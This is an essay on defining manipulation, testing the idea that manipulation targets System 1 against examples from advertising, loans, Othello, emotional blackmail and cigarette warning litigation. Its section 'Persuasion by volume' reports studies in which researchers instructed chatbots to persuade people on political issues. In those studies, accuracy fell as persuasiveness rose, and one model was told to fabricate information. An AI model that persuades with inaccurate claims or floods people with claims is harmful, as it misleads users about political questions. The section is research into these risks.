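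*Two minds, three ways* (Samson and Voyer, 2012) describes a classic 1983 experiment in which Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann showed people a magazine advertisement for a razor, endorsed by either a celebrity athlete or a member of the public. Some participants learned that they would receive a razor as a gift and that the advertised brand would soon be on trial sale in their area. Others learned that they would get toothpaste and that the trial would be somewhere else. The celebrity affected opinions of the razor among people who had little reason to care about razors, while the strength of the message mattered a great deal among those who had more reason to care.

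The experiment helps the route version of the test because it shows that researchers can find out what moved people without relying on what those people say about themselves. But it shows how much the route depends on the audience. Participants saw the same kind of advertisement in the same setting and responded differently because of what they expected to take home. If the peripheral route counts as System 1, an advertiser who prints the celebrity version in a magazine manipulates mainly the readers who aren't interested in buying a razor.

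Many other things affect which route people take. According to Samson and Voyer, people tend to examine arguments when they are experts on the subject or enjoy thinking. Time pressure, a second task and physiological arousal tend to make people rely more on superficial cues. A good mood usually makes them less critical, but it can make them pay closer attention to a message they expect to keep them cheerful.

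A single feature of a message can also work by either route. One buyer may like a watch because the brand name sounds expensive, while another takes the name as evidence that the company will honour its guarantee. Shelly Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model, a rival theory, holds that the same person can use shortcuts and careful assessment at the same time, for example by checking a product's specifications and then using the brand to judge its quality. Samson and Voyer report a 2004 study of how a message's framing affects persuasion, in which a model that allowed both at once fitted the data better.

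Researchers disagree about how well the two-route picture has held up. Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model* reports that a 2015 meta-analysis by Carpenter, covering 134 effects, broadly confirmed the model's central prediction. Critics reply that the model is hard to refute, because the same feature can count as a cue, an argument or a source of bias depending on how much people think. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) credit the two-route theories with explaining why a speaker's expertise matters more in some circumstances than others, but defend a single-route alternative. In that theory, a celebrity endorsement and a detailed argument are both evidence, but the endorsement takes less effort to process. If that theory is right, a defender of the strict test would have to explain why offering evidence that is easy to process is manipulative when offering more difficult evidence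 isn't.

### What the influencer can know

Testing a representative sample, as Sunstein recommends, can show that a message worked through quick reactions for, say, 60% of viewers, but not which ones. Under the route version, whether the message is manipulative has to be decided separately for each viewer. We could instead call a message manipulative if it works through quick reactions for most people who see it, but then whether it counts as manipulative could change when the advertiser moved it from a billboard to a specialist magazine.

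The person sending a message usually knows even less than the researcher about how the audience is thinking. Small details of a situation can alter how people think, and few advertisers know what their audience was looking at a minute earlier. In a commentary published with De Neys's article, Daphna Oyserman describes an experiment in which people rated wedding photographs before answering puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem. Half of them saw a conventional wedding, with a white dress and a tiered white cake. The others saw purple and green clothes and a cake decorated with cogs, and they scored higher on the puzzles. Oyserman's explanation is that the odd photographs signalled that something was wrong and so prompted people to reflect. The effect may not be robust, since it comes from one research group.

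Evans and Stanovich cite evidence that people who feel sure of their first answer spend less time reconsidering it, even on tasks where confidence is unrelated to accuracy. An influencer can exploit this by making a choice seem obvious, but he can't tell how sure any particular customer feels.

The aim version avoids these difficulties because it doesn't depend on what happens in the audience. But it requires influencers to have some idea of how their methods work, and many have none. The stallholder may have tried several signs and kept the one that made the most money, without ever wondering why it attracted people. If he isn't aiming at either system, he isn't manipulating his customers under the aim version, although he treats them much as a stallholder who understood the psychology would. A defender could say that aiming at an effect that in fact depends on System 1 is enough, but then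 the verdict depends on the route again. Klenk's definition handles the case more easily, because a stallholder who keeps whatever sign works is indifferent to whether it reveals reasons.

### Do default nudges need System 1?

Researchers can also be wrong about which system an influence uses. Defaults are the standard example of a System 1 nudge, and Jung and Mellers classified them that way in their surveys. The usual explanation is that people stay with the default through inertia, without considering the alternatives. But someone could also think about a default and conclude that whoever set it was recommending it, or that the choice isn't worth more of her time.

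Van Gestel, Adriaanse and De Ridder tested the usual explanation in *Do nudges make use of automatic processing?* (2021) by comparing the effect of a default under conditions that favoured Type 1 processing and conditions that favoured Type 2. The default influenced choices under both, and there was no good evidence that its effect depended on Type 1 processing.

The result counts against the argument that defaults are manipulative because they work only on people who aren't thinking. But one experiment on one kind of default can't show that people always think about defaults, and people who had time to deliberate may have used the time to justify an automatic choice. The result also affects how to interpret the surveys. The Americans who preferred information to defaults may have been reacting to a belief, possibly mistaken, about how defaults work, as participants in Khon and colleagues'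 studies reacted to their beliefs about how advertisements work.

### Does a graded test survive?

The sufficiency version is easier to defend than the strict test because it doesn't require two separate systems. It requires only that people deliberate more in some situations than in others, which nobody in the dispute denies. De Neys says his criticisms apply equally to single-process and dual-process theories. Evans and Stanovich, who insist on two types of thinking, also say that Type 2 thinking varies continuously from slow and careful to quick and casual. *The dual-system approach is a useful heuristic but does not accurately describe behavior* argues that researchers have to find out by experiment how far any given process has the features of either system, and a graded test is compatible with all of these claims.

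Researchers could make such a test measurable by using the psychologists' own method. They could show people an influence once when they are hurried or distracted, and again when they have time and a reason to think. If the effect largely disappears when people can think, the influence depends on their not deliberating and is manipulative to that extent. The celebrity in the razor advertisement would do badly on this test, but the friend who says "one in ten" would do well because his remark is just as convincing after an hour's thought. The default in van Gestel and colleagues' experiment would also do fairly well.

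This version avoids several earlier problems. It doesn't require a fixed boundary between intuition and deliberation, because it only compares degrees, and it doesn't treat quick understanding as a fault. It can't determine whether a particular person was manipulated, but it can rank messages by how much they rely on inattention, which may be all a regulator needs.

The test still gives wrong results in both directions. It can count a joke as manipulation because the joke is funnier to someone who doesn't analyse it, though a comedian doesn't manipulate his audience by telling it. It can fail to identify manipulation when the influence lasts because people use the extra time to justify their first reaction, as the customer at the large tray did. It also doesn't count influence as manipulation if the influence grows stronger with reflection. James's arguments against the existence of God would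 have had no effect on Jacques if he had been too distracted to follow them.

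## Misleading or pressing people who are thinking carefully

James is an unusual manipulator because his arguments may have been good. More familiar ways to manipulate a careful thinker are to lie to her, leave out facts she needs, give her more information than she can work through, or make it unpleasant to refuse. She may reason as well as anyone could and still do what the manipulator wanted.

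### False premises

When Iago hints that Desdemona is having an affair with Cassio, Othello asks for evidence: "I'll see before I doubt; when I doubt, prove". To supply it, Iago gets hold of a handkerchief that Othello gave Desdemona, leaves it in Cassio's lodgings and tells Othello he has seen Cassio wipe his beard with it. Later he has Othello watch from a distance while Cassio laughs about his mistress, Bianca, and Othello thinks Cassio is talking about Desdemona.

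Given this evidence, Othello's reasoning isn't bad. A husband who finds that another man has his wife's handkerchief has some reason to suspect her, and a friend he trusts has told him more. He reaches a false conclusion because Iago tampered with the evidence.

Iago also works on System 1. In *Defining Manipulation*, Sunstein calls him a master at producing emotional reactions, and Othello is soon too jealous to deliberate calmly. The test can therefore count Iago as a manipulator for stirring up that jealousy. But suppose Othello were a colder man who took a week to consider the accusation. Iago would have to rely more on faked evidence and less on jealousy. According to the route version, the better his fakes were, the less of a manipulator he would be.

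Defenders of the test can reply that lying is a separate wrong. Several definitions in *Defining Manipulation* exclude influence that involves lies or deception. Sunstein quotes Arnold Isenberg's account of a lie as a statement that the speaker doesn't believe but wants someone else to believe. That account covers the story about Cassio's beard, but leaving a handkerchief in a room isn't a statement, so defenders have to exclude deception as well as lies.

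With both excluded, the reply handles the colder Othello fairly well. One could reasonably say that Iago deceived him and that "manipulated" adds nothing. The reply is less convincing for the play as Shakespeare wrote it, because Othello's jealousy comes from the false evidence, and calling half of a single plan deception and the other half manipulation is artificial. Sunstein also objects to lies and manipulation on much the same grounds. He argues that a liar tries to change what people do without asking them to choose in light of the relevant facts, and he even allows that manipulation could be a "master concept" that includes lying.

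Another option is to add falsehood to the test. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) do something similar for AI-written text in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. They call such text manipulative if it is likely to change people's beliefs or behaviour by exploiting cognitive biases and heuristics or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to damage their decision-making. Exploiting biases is close to targeting System 1, but misrepresenting information isn't. A definition with both parts gives the right answer about Iago, but accepting it means admitting that some manipulation doesn't depend on System 1.

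### True facts, carefully chosen

Iago tells the truth when it suits him. He reminds Othello that Desdemona deceived her father to marry him, but leaves out everything that would make this less damning.

*Defining Manipulation* gives several commercial examples. A man selling his house stresses that it has needed no repairs for ten years, although it will clearly need plenty in the next six months. A hotel advertises rooms at "just $200 a night" and doesn't mention another $90 in resort, cleaning and beach fees. A traveller who compares that price with the $250 charged by a hotel with no extra fees will subtract correctly and conclude that the first hotel saves her $50 a night, when it actually costs $40 a night more.

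Sunstein classifies the house sale as deception without lying, because the buyer ends up with a false belief. Anyone who has already set deception aside can also set aside this case and the hotel case. But selecting facts doesn't always produce a false belief. Sunstein mentions laws that would make sellers disclose genetically modified ingredients. A shopper who reads the label learns something true, but opponents of these laws say it makes her worry when there is no objective reason for concern. Sunstein finds it plausible to call that manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry raises a similar worry about nutrition labels, which may lead people to choose food for their health rather than for its taste.

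One could answer that a label attracts attention automatically, so anyone who relies on its prominence is targeting System 1. That answer works for a large warning on the front of a packet, but not for a financial adviser who sends his client ten pages on the studies that favour a fund and nothing on the studies that don't. The client may read every page carefully, and the adviser may hope that she does.

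Everyone who communicates has to leave something out, as Breakey's example of the abortion debate showed, but that doesn't excuse every choice of what to leave out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry makes this point about framing with the example of a crowded subway car. Passengers can't avoid bumping into each other, but Jones still does wrong if he deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door to make him late for his interview.

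Incomplete information can also mislead people without anyone manipulating them. El-Sayed and colleagues describe someone who is persuaded to give a child a nutritious meal and has no way of knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. The persuader may have made an honest mistake, or he may have known about the allergy and kept quiet, which would be much worse. The persuaded person's thinking is the same in both cases, so a test based only on that thinking can't distinguish them.

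### Two loans

Full disclosure can mislead people too. Suppose a woman wants to borrow $10,000 for three years and has two offers.

| | Loan A | Loan B |
|---|---|---|
| Advertised interest rate | 9% | 6% |
| Arrangement fee, added to the loan | None | $400 |
| Monthly payment | $318.00 | $316.39 |
| Total of 36 payments | $11,448 | $11,390 |
| Account fee of $8 a month | None | $288 |
| Closing fee | None | $120 |
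| Total she pays | $11,448 | $11,798 |

Loan B has the lower rate and the lower monthly payment. She doesn't trust advertised rates, so she multiplies each monthly payment by 36 and finds that Loan B is $58 cheaper. Once fees are included, it costs $350 more. The lender disclosed both the account fee and the closing fee in the agreement, but on different pages, among thirty other charges that she will probably never pay, such as the fee for a duplicate statement. She could sort this out in an evening for two loans, but with eight, each with its own set of fees, she might spend a weekend on it and still get it wrong.

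Van Osselaer (2016), in *Manipulating System 2 and the Illusion of Caveat Emptor*, argues that the worst manipulation of consumers often misleads or presses people who are thinking carefully. He is replying to Sunstein's "Fifty Shades of Manipulation", and he first agrees with Sunstein that almost anything a marketer does, even choosing the order of information, makes some options or benefits more noticeable and so affects choices in subtle and often subconscious ways. If manipulation means a lack of reflection, he says, "you can't not manipulate". He also agrees that some of this influence does little harm. It may even benefit consumers by making a product more enjoyable, as an elegant bottle might for a wine.

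Van Osselaer mainly argues that a definition based mostly on a lack of deliberation misses several kinds of influence that are particularly harmful and that most consumers would consider manipulative. People who make financial decisions often try to think carefully, but the amount and complexity of the information overwhelm them. This leads to what he calls "confusopolies", markets in which offers are so hard to compare that firms have little need to compete on price. He concludes that we should have less confidence in the principle of *caveat emptor* ("let the buyer beware"). The principle assumes that careful buyers can protect themselves, but these buyers choose badly despite taking care.

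*Manipulation, Welfare, and Dignity* (Sunstein, 2016), a reply to van Osselaer and six other commentators, separates what manipulation is from what is wrong with it and when it might be justified. That distinction weakens part of van Osselaer's argument, because confusing loan agreements might do far more harm than sentimental advertisements without being manipulation. His objection to the definition therefore depends on whether people would call the confusion manipulative. They probably would if the lender split up the fees to make them hard to add, but probably not if the loan was complicated because tax law is complicated.

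Sunstein's later view is close to van Osselaer's. In *Defining Manipulation*, he writes that someone who makes things very complicated, to stop people understanding them and get the choice he wants, is "certainly manipulating them". He adds that manipulation works because it "targets System 1 or overwhelms System 2". By including System 2, he gives up the claim that all manipulation works through System 1. In 2015, he described manipulation as influence that doesn't sufficiently engage people's capacity to deliberate. That fits Loan B poorly, since the borrower spends an entire evening deliberating. In 2025, he describes it as influence that doesn't respect that capacity, which fits what the lender does much better.

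Firms can have good commercial reasons to confuse people. Persson (2018), in *Attention manipulation and information overload*, models a firm that must disclose certain facts by law. The firm may deliberately flood buyers with information so that they miss the facts that matter to their finances, or it may make the product more complex. Several firms competing for attention can also leave buyers knowing less than before. If none of them intended that, it is hard to say who manipulated the buyers. A model of this kind does not show how often firms act on these motives.

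The best defense of the test is that overload pushes people back onto System 1. A borrower with eight agreements in front of her may give up and take the lowest advertised rate, or choose a bank whose name she knows. Either way she is using a shortcut, and the lender may have been counting on that. This probably describes many real borrowers, but not the woman who multiplied the payments by 36, because she kept reasoning and reached the wrong total. Stopping there shouldn't count as a shortcut, since every calculation has to stop somewhere. If stopping too early were enough to make thinking System 1, almost nobody's thinking about a mortgage would count as System 2.

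Measuring whether an influence weakens when people have more time to think doesn't help much either. If an extra hour would let most borrowers find the cheaper loan, Loan B correctly counts as manipulative. But van Osselaer's buyers are already trying hard, so more time may not help them. If the agreement is so confusing that another hour makes no difference, the lender doesn't count as manipulative under this measure.

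In *A Welfarist Approach to Manipulation*, another reply to Sunstein, Baron (2016) looks at the quality of reflection instead of the amount. He says good reflection is actively open-minded and serves the person's goals. In his view, manipulation is designed to prevent such reflection or the choice it would have led to, and it can coexist with reflection that merely bolsters an option the person already favours. This definition covers a lender who designs his fees so that careful people choose the wrong loan. But to apply it, we have to know which loan the borrower would have chosen if she had reflected well, not just which system she used.

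### Persuasion by volume

Large experiments have tested what happens when AI chatbots try to persuade people with many facts. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults talk with one of 19 language models. The researchers instructed each model to persuade the person of a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average, and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation.

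The researchers also randomly assigned each model one of eight strategies, such as telling stories, recasting the issue in terms of the person's moral values, or concentrating on facts and evidence. Concentrating on facts and evidence worked best, shifting opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points when the only instruction was to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to moral values did worse than that basic instruction.

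Hackenburg and colleagues then counted the factual claims in each conversation. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all experimental conditions, and 75% among models that had received their final training from commercial developers. These are comparisons between conditions, so they don't prove that the claims caused the persuasion. The correlation across strategies was also imprecise, with a mean of 0.76 and a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.99.

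Accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. An automated fact-checker, whose ratings agreed well with those of professionals, judged 81% of all claims accurate. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the conditions the researchers identified as most persuasive, models made about 22 claims per conversation and nearly 30% were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16% across all conditions.

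The false claims may not have been what persuaded people. Hackenburg and colleagues found that one model was no more persuasive when told to make up information than when simply told to use information. This is a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But they also found no link between inaccurate claims and persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims.

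In a follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which AI systems and humans tried to persuade 6,923 people over 18,978 conversations. The AI systems shifted opinion 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues and been paid to research them. The AI wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited an AI to replying at human length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had trained for eight hours with a coaching tool.

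The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also bad at spotting falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt the persuader had lied or made things up.

A message full of facts need not engage System 2, so these results don't necessarily show that facts and arguments addressed to System 2 can move people further than stories or moral appeals. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible reasons why more claims persuade more. Each claim may add a little weight, a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that convinces a particular person, or people may treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. The last is a mental shortcut, and it could work on someone who hadn't understood any of the claims. The researchers say they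 can't distinguish between these explanations with their data. They also suggest that long, rapid messages may have given people less opportunity to think of objections.

The follow-up survey in September 2026 is weak evidence against the idea that the AI's effect depended on people not thinking. Theories with two routes to persuasion predict that opinions people adopt without much thought will fade sooner. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's effect therefore hadn't faded any faster, but so little was left of either effect that it is hard to conclude more.

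The accuracy figures don't measure manipulation either. A model can make false claims without any intention to mislead, and a definition that requires that intention wouldn't count them as manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues' definition might, because it depends on how the text is likely to affect people's decisions. A campaign that knows its chatbot becomes less accurate as it becomes more persuasive, and uses it anyway, is easier to blame. On the other hand, 37 true claims in a few minutes could overwhelm a voter much as Loan B overwhelms a borrower.

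### Pressure in the open

Some manipulators don't mislead anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of Irving, who wants Tonya to change her plans, and lists tactics he might use. One, which people call emotional blackmail, is to make it clear that he will withdraw his friendship, sulk or become unpleasant to be around if she goes ahead.

Suppose Tonya plans to spend the weekend with her sister, and Irving wants her to help him move house. She would rather see her sister, but not if it means two weeks of Irving sulking, so she helps him move. She is right that he would sulk, and she has weighed that sensibly against a weekend away. Irving has influenced her choice by making one of her options worse, without interfering with her reasoning.

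None of the three versions of the test counts this as manipulation. Irving aims at Tonya's judgment of costs and benefits, her judgment produces the decision, and she has as long as she likes to think about it. The test didn't count the surgeon's threat as manipulation either, but that seemed right because the threat was coercion.

This suggests the reply that emotional blackmail is just mild coercion. The reply fits the philosopher Joel Feinberg's idea, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, of a scale of force running from simple requests to physical compulsion. It works well when the threatened harm is serious. In *Defining Manipulation*, Sunstein is willing to say that an employer coerces workers by threatening to fire them if they won't work on Saturdays, and one could say the same of a husband who threatens to leave his wife without money if she visits her family.

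The reply doesn't work for Irving. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry also quotes, reserve the word "coercion" for incentives so strong that nobody could reasonably expect a rational person to resist them. Plenty of rational people would go to see their sister and put up with the sulking. If any unwelcome consequence were enough for coercion, a library that charged ten cents a day for overdue books would be coercing its readers.

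Some pressure may work through System 1 after all. The philosopher Michael Cholbi suggests that a manipulator can wear down someone's resistance until she forms intentions that don't reflect her considered values. He draws on research into ego depletion, the idea that self-control runs out with use, though psychologists have had trouble reproducing the findings. Still, most parents will recognise saying yes to the fifteenth request because they are too tired to say no again. That kind of nagging can count as manipulation under the test, but not the kind that works because a parent calmly decides to give in for the sake of peace.

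Sunstein would not count these cases as manipulation. In a note to *Defining Manipulation*, he says that he doesn't consider pressure a form of manipulation, although he thinks that making people feel guilty can be. He gives the example of his grandmother, who wanted his mother to visit and told her, "You really should visit us. We'll probably die soon." His mother felt manipulated.

The aim version of the test gives the right answer about the grandmother, because she was presumably hoping to make her daughter-in-law feel guilty, even though the daughter-in-law was detached enough to joke about it. Irving, by contrast, doesn't need Tonya to feel guilty or be tired. He would be happy for her to list the pros and cons, as long as the list included the sulking.

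## Appeals to emotion and habit that seem fair

The System 1 test also implies that all influence through System 1 is manipulation, but many everyday cases seem to be counterexamples. A passenger shouts "Look out!" and the driver brakes. A mother asks a boy who has been teasing a classmate to imagine being teased himself, and he feels ashamed. A road safety film shows a wrecked car, and viewers put their phones away. A candidate wears a good suit to an interview. A friend sounds delighted as she suggests a day at the lake. Each of these influences works largely through quick reactions, yet hardly anyone would call it manipulation.

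A defender of the strict test could consistently accept that they are all manipulators and add that manipulation is often harmless. But then calling something manipulative gives people little reason to object to it. The defender could instead say that manipulation is always wrong, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that if it also covers everything except coercion and rational persuasion, then rational persuasion is the only legitimate way to influence anyone, which few people would accept.

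### What makes them acceptable

A passenger's shouted warning seems fair because the driver has no time to deliberate and the passenger didn't create the danger. A salesman who says his offer ends in ten minutes also leaves his customer little time, but he created the deadline himself. The danger must also be real. If the passenger shouts on an empty road as a joke, the driver brakes just as automatically but has grounds for complaint.

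The mother's appeal seems fair because the boy's shame fits the facts. Teasing hurts, and imagining the hurt makes him notice a reason to stop that he already had. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry similarly allows that it may not be manipulative to arouse guilt in someone who is planning something seriously wrong. In Sunstein's example, a politician argues for same-sex marriage with an emotional description of same-sex couples' lives. The description may move a listener before she could state any argument, but a law's effect on the people it governs is plainly relevant to whether the law is good.

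The road safety film can also be excused because, as Sunstein says, people can understand campaigns of this kind as helping with problems of self-control. A driver may have decided long ago, after deliberating, that he shouldn't text at the wheel, yet still reach for his phone without thinking when it buzzes. A flash of fear helps him keep to his decision.

The suit is acceptable because interviewers know that candidates dress up and can allow for it. Sunstein goes further, saying that a job applicant who studies social influence and the workings of System 1 may use that knowledge, within limits, because everyone involved knows what the meeting is for. He says much the same about advertisements and campaign speeches, though he thinks it would be "extravagant" to claim that audiences have agreed to every kind of manipulation.

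Mutual understanding doesn't always make an appeal to emotion or habit fair. An interviewer who understands the effect of a candidate's suit can look past it and ask about the candidate's work, but a warning about subliminal pictures wouldn't help a cinema audience. Mutual understanding doesn't excuse an open guilt trip either.

Barnhill describes two cases of flirting that are hard to tell apart by mutual understanding alone. In one, someone asks another person out in a cute, flirtatious way, which needn't be manipulation. In the other, a stubborn heart patient takes his pills only after a nurse flirtatiously asks whether he is going to make her beg. Barnhill counts this as manipulation, although the medicine is good for him. A plausible explanation for the difference is that flirting gives some idea of what the date would be like, whereas the nurse's charm has nothing to do with whether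 the medicine works.

A similar explanation works for the cheerful friend. If she is looking forward to the lake, she is giving her listener honest evidence that the day will be fun. If she dreads the trip and is faking enthusiasm because she needs a lift, she is manipulating her listener with the same tone. Trying to improve someone's mood isn't manipulation in itself. Sunstein says that taking people to lunch to cheer them up doesn't count unless it is also an attempt to influence their choices. By that standard, it is odd that his examples of manipulation include an experiment in which Facebook showed 689,003 people positive or negative stories to see how their moods changed.

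In several of these cases, the innocent and manipulative versions work through the same mental process. The driver brakes automatically whether or not the danger is real, and the listener warms to a cheerful voice whether or not the cheerfulness is sincere. Therefore, not all System 1 influence is manipulation, unless the test's defender uses "manipulation" much more broadly than most people do.

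### Why Sunstein says "sufficiently"

Sunstein considers a definition that counts influence as manipulative to the extent that it does not engage people's capacity for reflective choice. He rejects it, using the cheerful friend, the politician and a graphic government campaign against texting while driving as counterexamples. He says people could argue at length about whether these influences engage reflection, but even if they don't, it doesn't follow that anyone has been manipulated. He therefore adds "sufficiently" before "engage". The word is meant to suggest that someone has "tricked or fooled" people in some way, or at least has not "adequately engaged" their ability to deliberate.

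"Tricked or fooled" adds a real condition but moves the definition towards deception, while "adequately" is only another word for "sufficiently". Sunstein also wavers on the texting campaign. He first uses it to show that an emotional message need not be manipulative, but later discusses it as a possible case of justified manipulation, with a note that it might not be manipulation at all.

The word can still give some guidance. Sunstein objects to manipulation because it gets people to choose without properly assessing the costs and benefits on their own terms. So we can ask what a person needs to consider to make a particular choice, and whether the influence left her a fair chance to consider it. Choosing a sandwich takes far less thought than choosing a pension. These questions have reasonably clear answers in some of Sunstein's harder cases, though not always for the reasons he gives.

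Loss framing is one appeal to emotion that can seem fair. An energy agency can tell a householder that insulation would save her $200 a year, or that she is losing $200 a year without it. The second version will probably move her more, but both give her the figure she needs to compare with the price of insulation. This supports Sunstein's tentative view that such a campaign isn't manipulative. He takes a different view of the banks that urged customers to "STAY PROTECTED" with overdraft cover or not to "lose" it, and he mentions the banks' self-interest and the context.

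A customer deciding about overdraft cover needs to think about what it costs, and the banks' slogans direct her attention to danger and away from the fees. This is a better explanation of why the banks are manipulative than their self-interest, and it implies that a non-profit bank with the same slogans would also be manipulating its customers. Self-interest can't be the reason on Sunstein's definition, which is about deliberation, and he himself says that someone can be manipulated into buying a car she ends up enjoying.

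Information about other people's behaviour raises a different problem. Researchers distinguish descriptive norms (what people do) from injunctive norms (what people think others ought to do). Descriptive norms usually have more influence, but if most people are behaving badly, it can be better to mention only the injunctive norm. Suppose 70% of a town's residents drop litter and 90% disapprove of it. An official who knows the research puts up posters that mention only the 90%.

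Sunstein accepts that some people might call it manipulative to choose whichever wording has the largest effect. But he thinks calling a truthful official manipulative would stretch the concept, because what others do or think can be part of careful deliberation. That seems right about litter, since a resident doesn't need to know how many of her neighbours drop it to decide whether she should. It is less convincing if the official is asking her to give up her car to reduce traffic. If most of her neighbours approve of giving up their cars but few have done it, her sacrifice may achieve very little. A poster that mentions only their approval is truthful but leaves out something she needs to know, so truthfulness isn't enough to clear the official of manipulation.

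Defaults are harder to judge. An official might set office printers to use both sides of the paper, supply households with green electricity unless they opt out, or enrol workers in a pension automatically. Psychologists disagree about how much defaults depend on automatic thinking. Sunstein says that a default isn't manipulative if people treat it as advice, but concedes that if they keep it through inertia, the official is in a sense exploiting System 1. He replies that people would also stay with an opt-in rule, and that nobody can get through life without defaults. As long as the official hides nothing, choosing one default over another isn't manipulation.

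The analogy of the crowded subway car is a good reply to part of this, since unavoidable bumping doesn't excuse a deliberate shove. Sunstein's better argument is that people reject defaults they dislike when opting out is easy. One study he cites looked at thermostat settings in OECD offices.

Even so, the same default rule can matter much more in one setting than another. Double-sided printing affects a few sheets of paper, while automatic enrolment in a pension can affect a worker's pay for decades. If how much deliberation is enough depends on the question, a pension default should come with more, such as a clear letter and a reminder. Sunstein nevertheless judges all three defaults the same way.

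So "sufficiently" directs attention to what a person needs in order to decide, and doesn't just restate the verdict. But it sets no threshold, so people who disagree about how much is enough will disagree about what is manipulative. Sunstein says that Barnhill's phrase about making someone fall short of ideals is an attempt to capture the same idea. If so, his definition depends on a standard for how people ought to decide as well as a description of how they do.

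### Judgments that are properly automatic

The word "sufficiently" does not help with the problem, which Sunstein credits to Barnhill, of judgments that call for no deliberation, such as being attracted to someone at a party.

Suppose Clara meets Tom and likes him immediately. Her friend Ruth wants her to lose interest. Ruth could tell Clara that Tom is married, which would be an honest way to change an automatic attraction. Instead, she mentions Tom whenever they're talking about something disgusting, and makes sure Clara keeps seeing an unflattering photograph of him. After a few weeks, Clara's attraction has gone and she doesn't know why. Ruth didn't engage Clara's deliberation, but none was required, so the sufficiency version doesn't count this as manipulation, though most people probably would.

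Sunstein raises the possibility that non-deliberative attempts to change properly automatic judgments should also count as manipulation, but doesn't pursue it. As a general rule, this would count far too many acts as manipulation. A father who keeps cooking spinach well until his daughter likes it changes an automatic judgment by a non-deliberative method, and someone who plays a favourite record for a friend is attempting the same thing. The strict test classifies Ruth's case correctly, but only by classifying the father's case the same way.

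The father differs from Ruth because he gives his daughter more experience of spinach, and tasting a food is how people find out whether they like it. Ruth's disgusting associations have nothing to do with Tom. Flirting for a date differs in the same way from flirting to get a patient to take his medicine. Both differences depend on whether the influence is relevant to the thing being judged.

### Cigarette warnings

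Americans have argued for more than fifteen years about whether the government may use frightening pictures to warn people about smoking. In 2009, Congress required cigarette packets to carry one of nine new written warnings, such as "Smoking can kill you", with colour pictures. The words and picture together had to cover the top half of the front and back of the packet. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) chose nine pictures in 2011, after an online study of 18,000 people that measured, among other things, whether a picture made viewers feel "depressed", "discouraged" or "afraid". One picture showed a man smoking through a hole in his throat, another a crying woman, and a third a dead man with staples in his chest. The FDA also required the number of a helpline, 1-800-QUIT-NOW.

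Five tobacco companies sued and won, and the FDA lost its appeal to the D.C. Circuit in *R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Company v. Food & Drug Administration* (2012). The judges had to decide whether the government could force companies to print these warnings, not whether the warnings manipulated smokers. But the majority's reasoning partly resembles the System 1 test. Two of the three judges held that the pictures were not "purely factual", partly because the FDA mainly intended them to provoke an emotional response. They accepted that none of the pictures was patently false, but called them "unabashed attempts to evoke emotion (and perhaps embarrassment) and browbeat consumers into quitting". They rejected the rule because the FDA had not provided "a shred of evidence" that the pictures would directly reduce the number of Americans who smoke.

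Judge Rogers dissented, arguing that a message can be accurate, emotive and persuasive at once, and that anyone who understands what smoking does is likely to have an emotional reaction. She said the companies' argument would give the government less freedom to require warnings the more worrying a product's effects are. She also thought the majority should have considered the pictures together with the words. The man with the hole in his throat appeared beside "Cigarettes are addictive", and the government's lawyer had told the court that half of patients with head and neck cancer continue to smoke. Rogers made an exception for the helpline number, which didn't directly disclose any health facts.

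The FDA tried again in 2020 with eleven warnings and more clinical pictures, made by a medical illustrator. According to ABC News' *Supreme Court won’t hear challenge to graphic cigarette warning labels*, the pictures include damaged lungs, feet blackened by poor blood flow and a woman with a large growth on her neck. This time, the FDA said its purpose was to improve public understanding, not to reduce smoking.

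A different appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, upheld the new warnings against the companies' free speech challenge. Judge Smith (2024), in *R J Reynolds Tobacco Company versus Food & Drug Administration*, wrote that the warnings were factual and uncontroversial despite any emotional impact. He quoted another appeals court's earlier ruling that facts can "provoke an emotional response, spark controversy, and even overwhelm reason" without becoming opinions. He also distinguished the new pictures from those of 2011, saying the new ones were meant to draw attention to the warning and show a possible medical consequence, so any emotional response was incidental.

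This ruling doesn't settle whether the fear the pictures cause is proportionate. Smith used "factual" narrowly, so a warning can be factual even if it exaggerates a scientifically supported risk or concentrates on less common conditions. He treated accuracy as part of the separate question of whether a warning is controversial.

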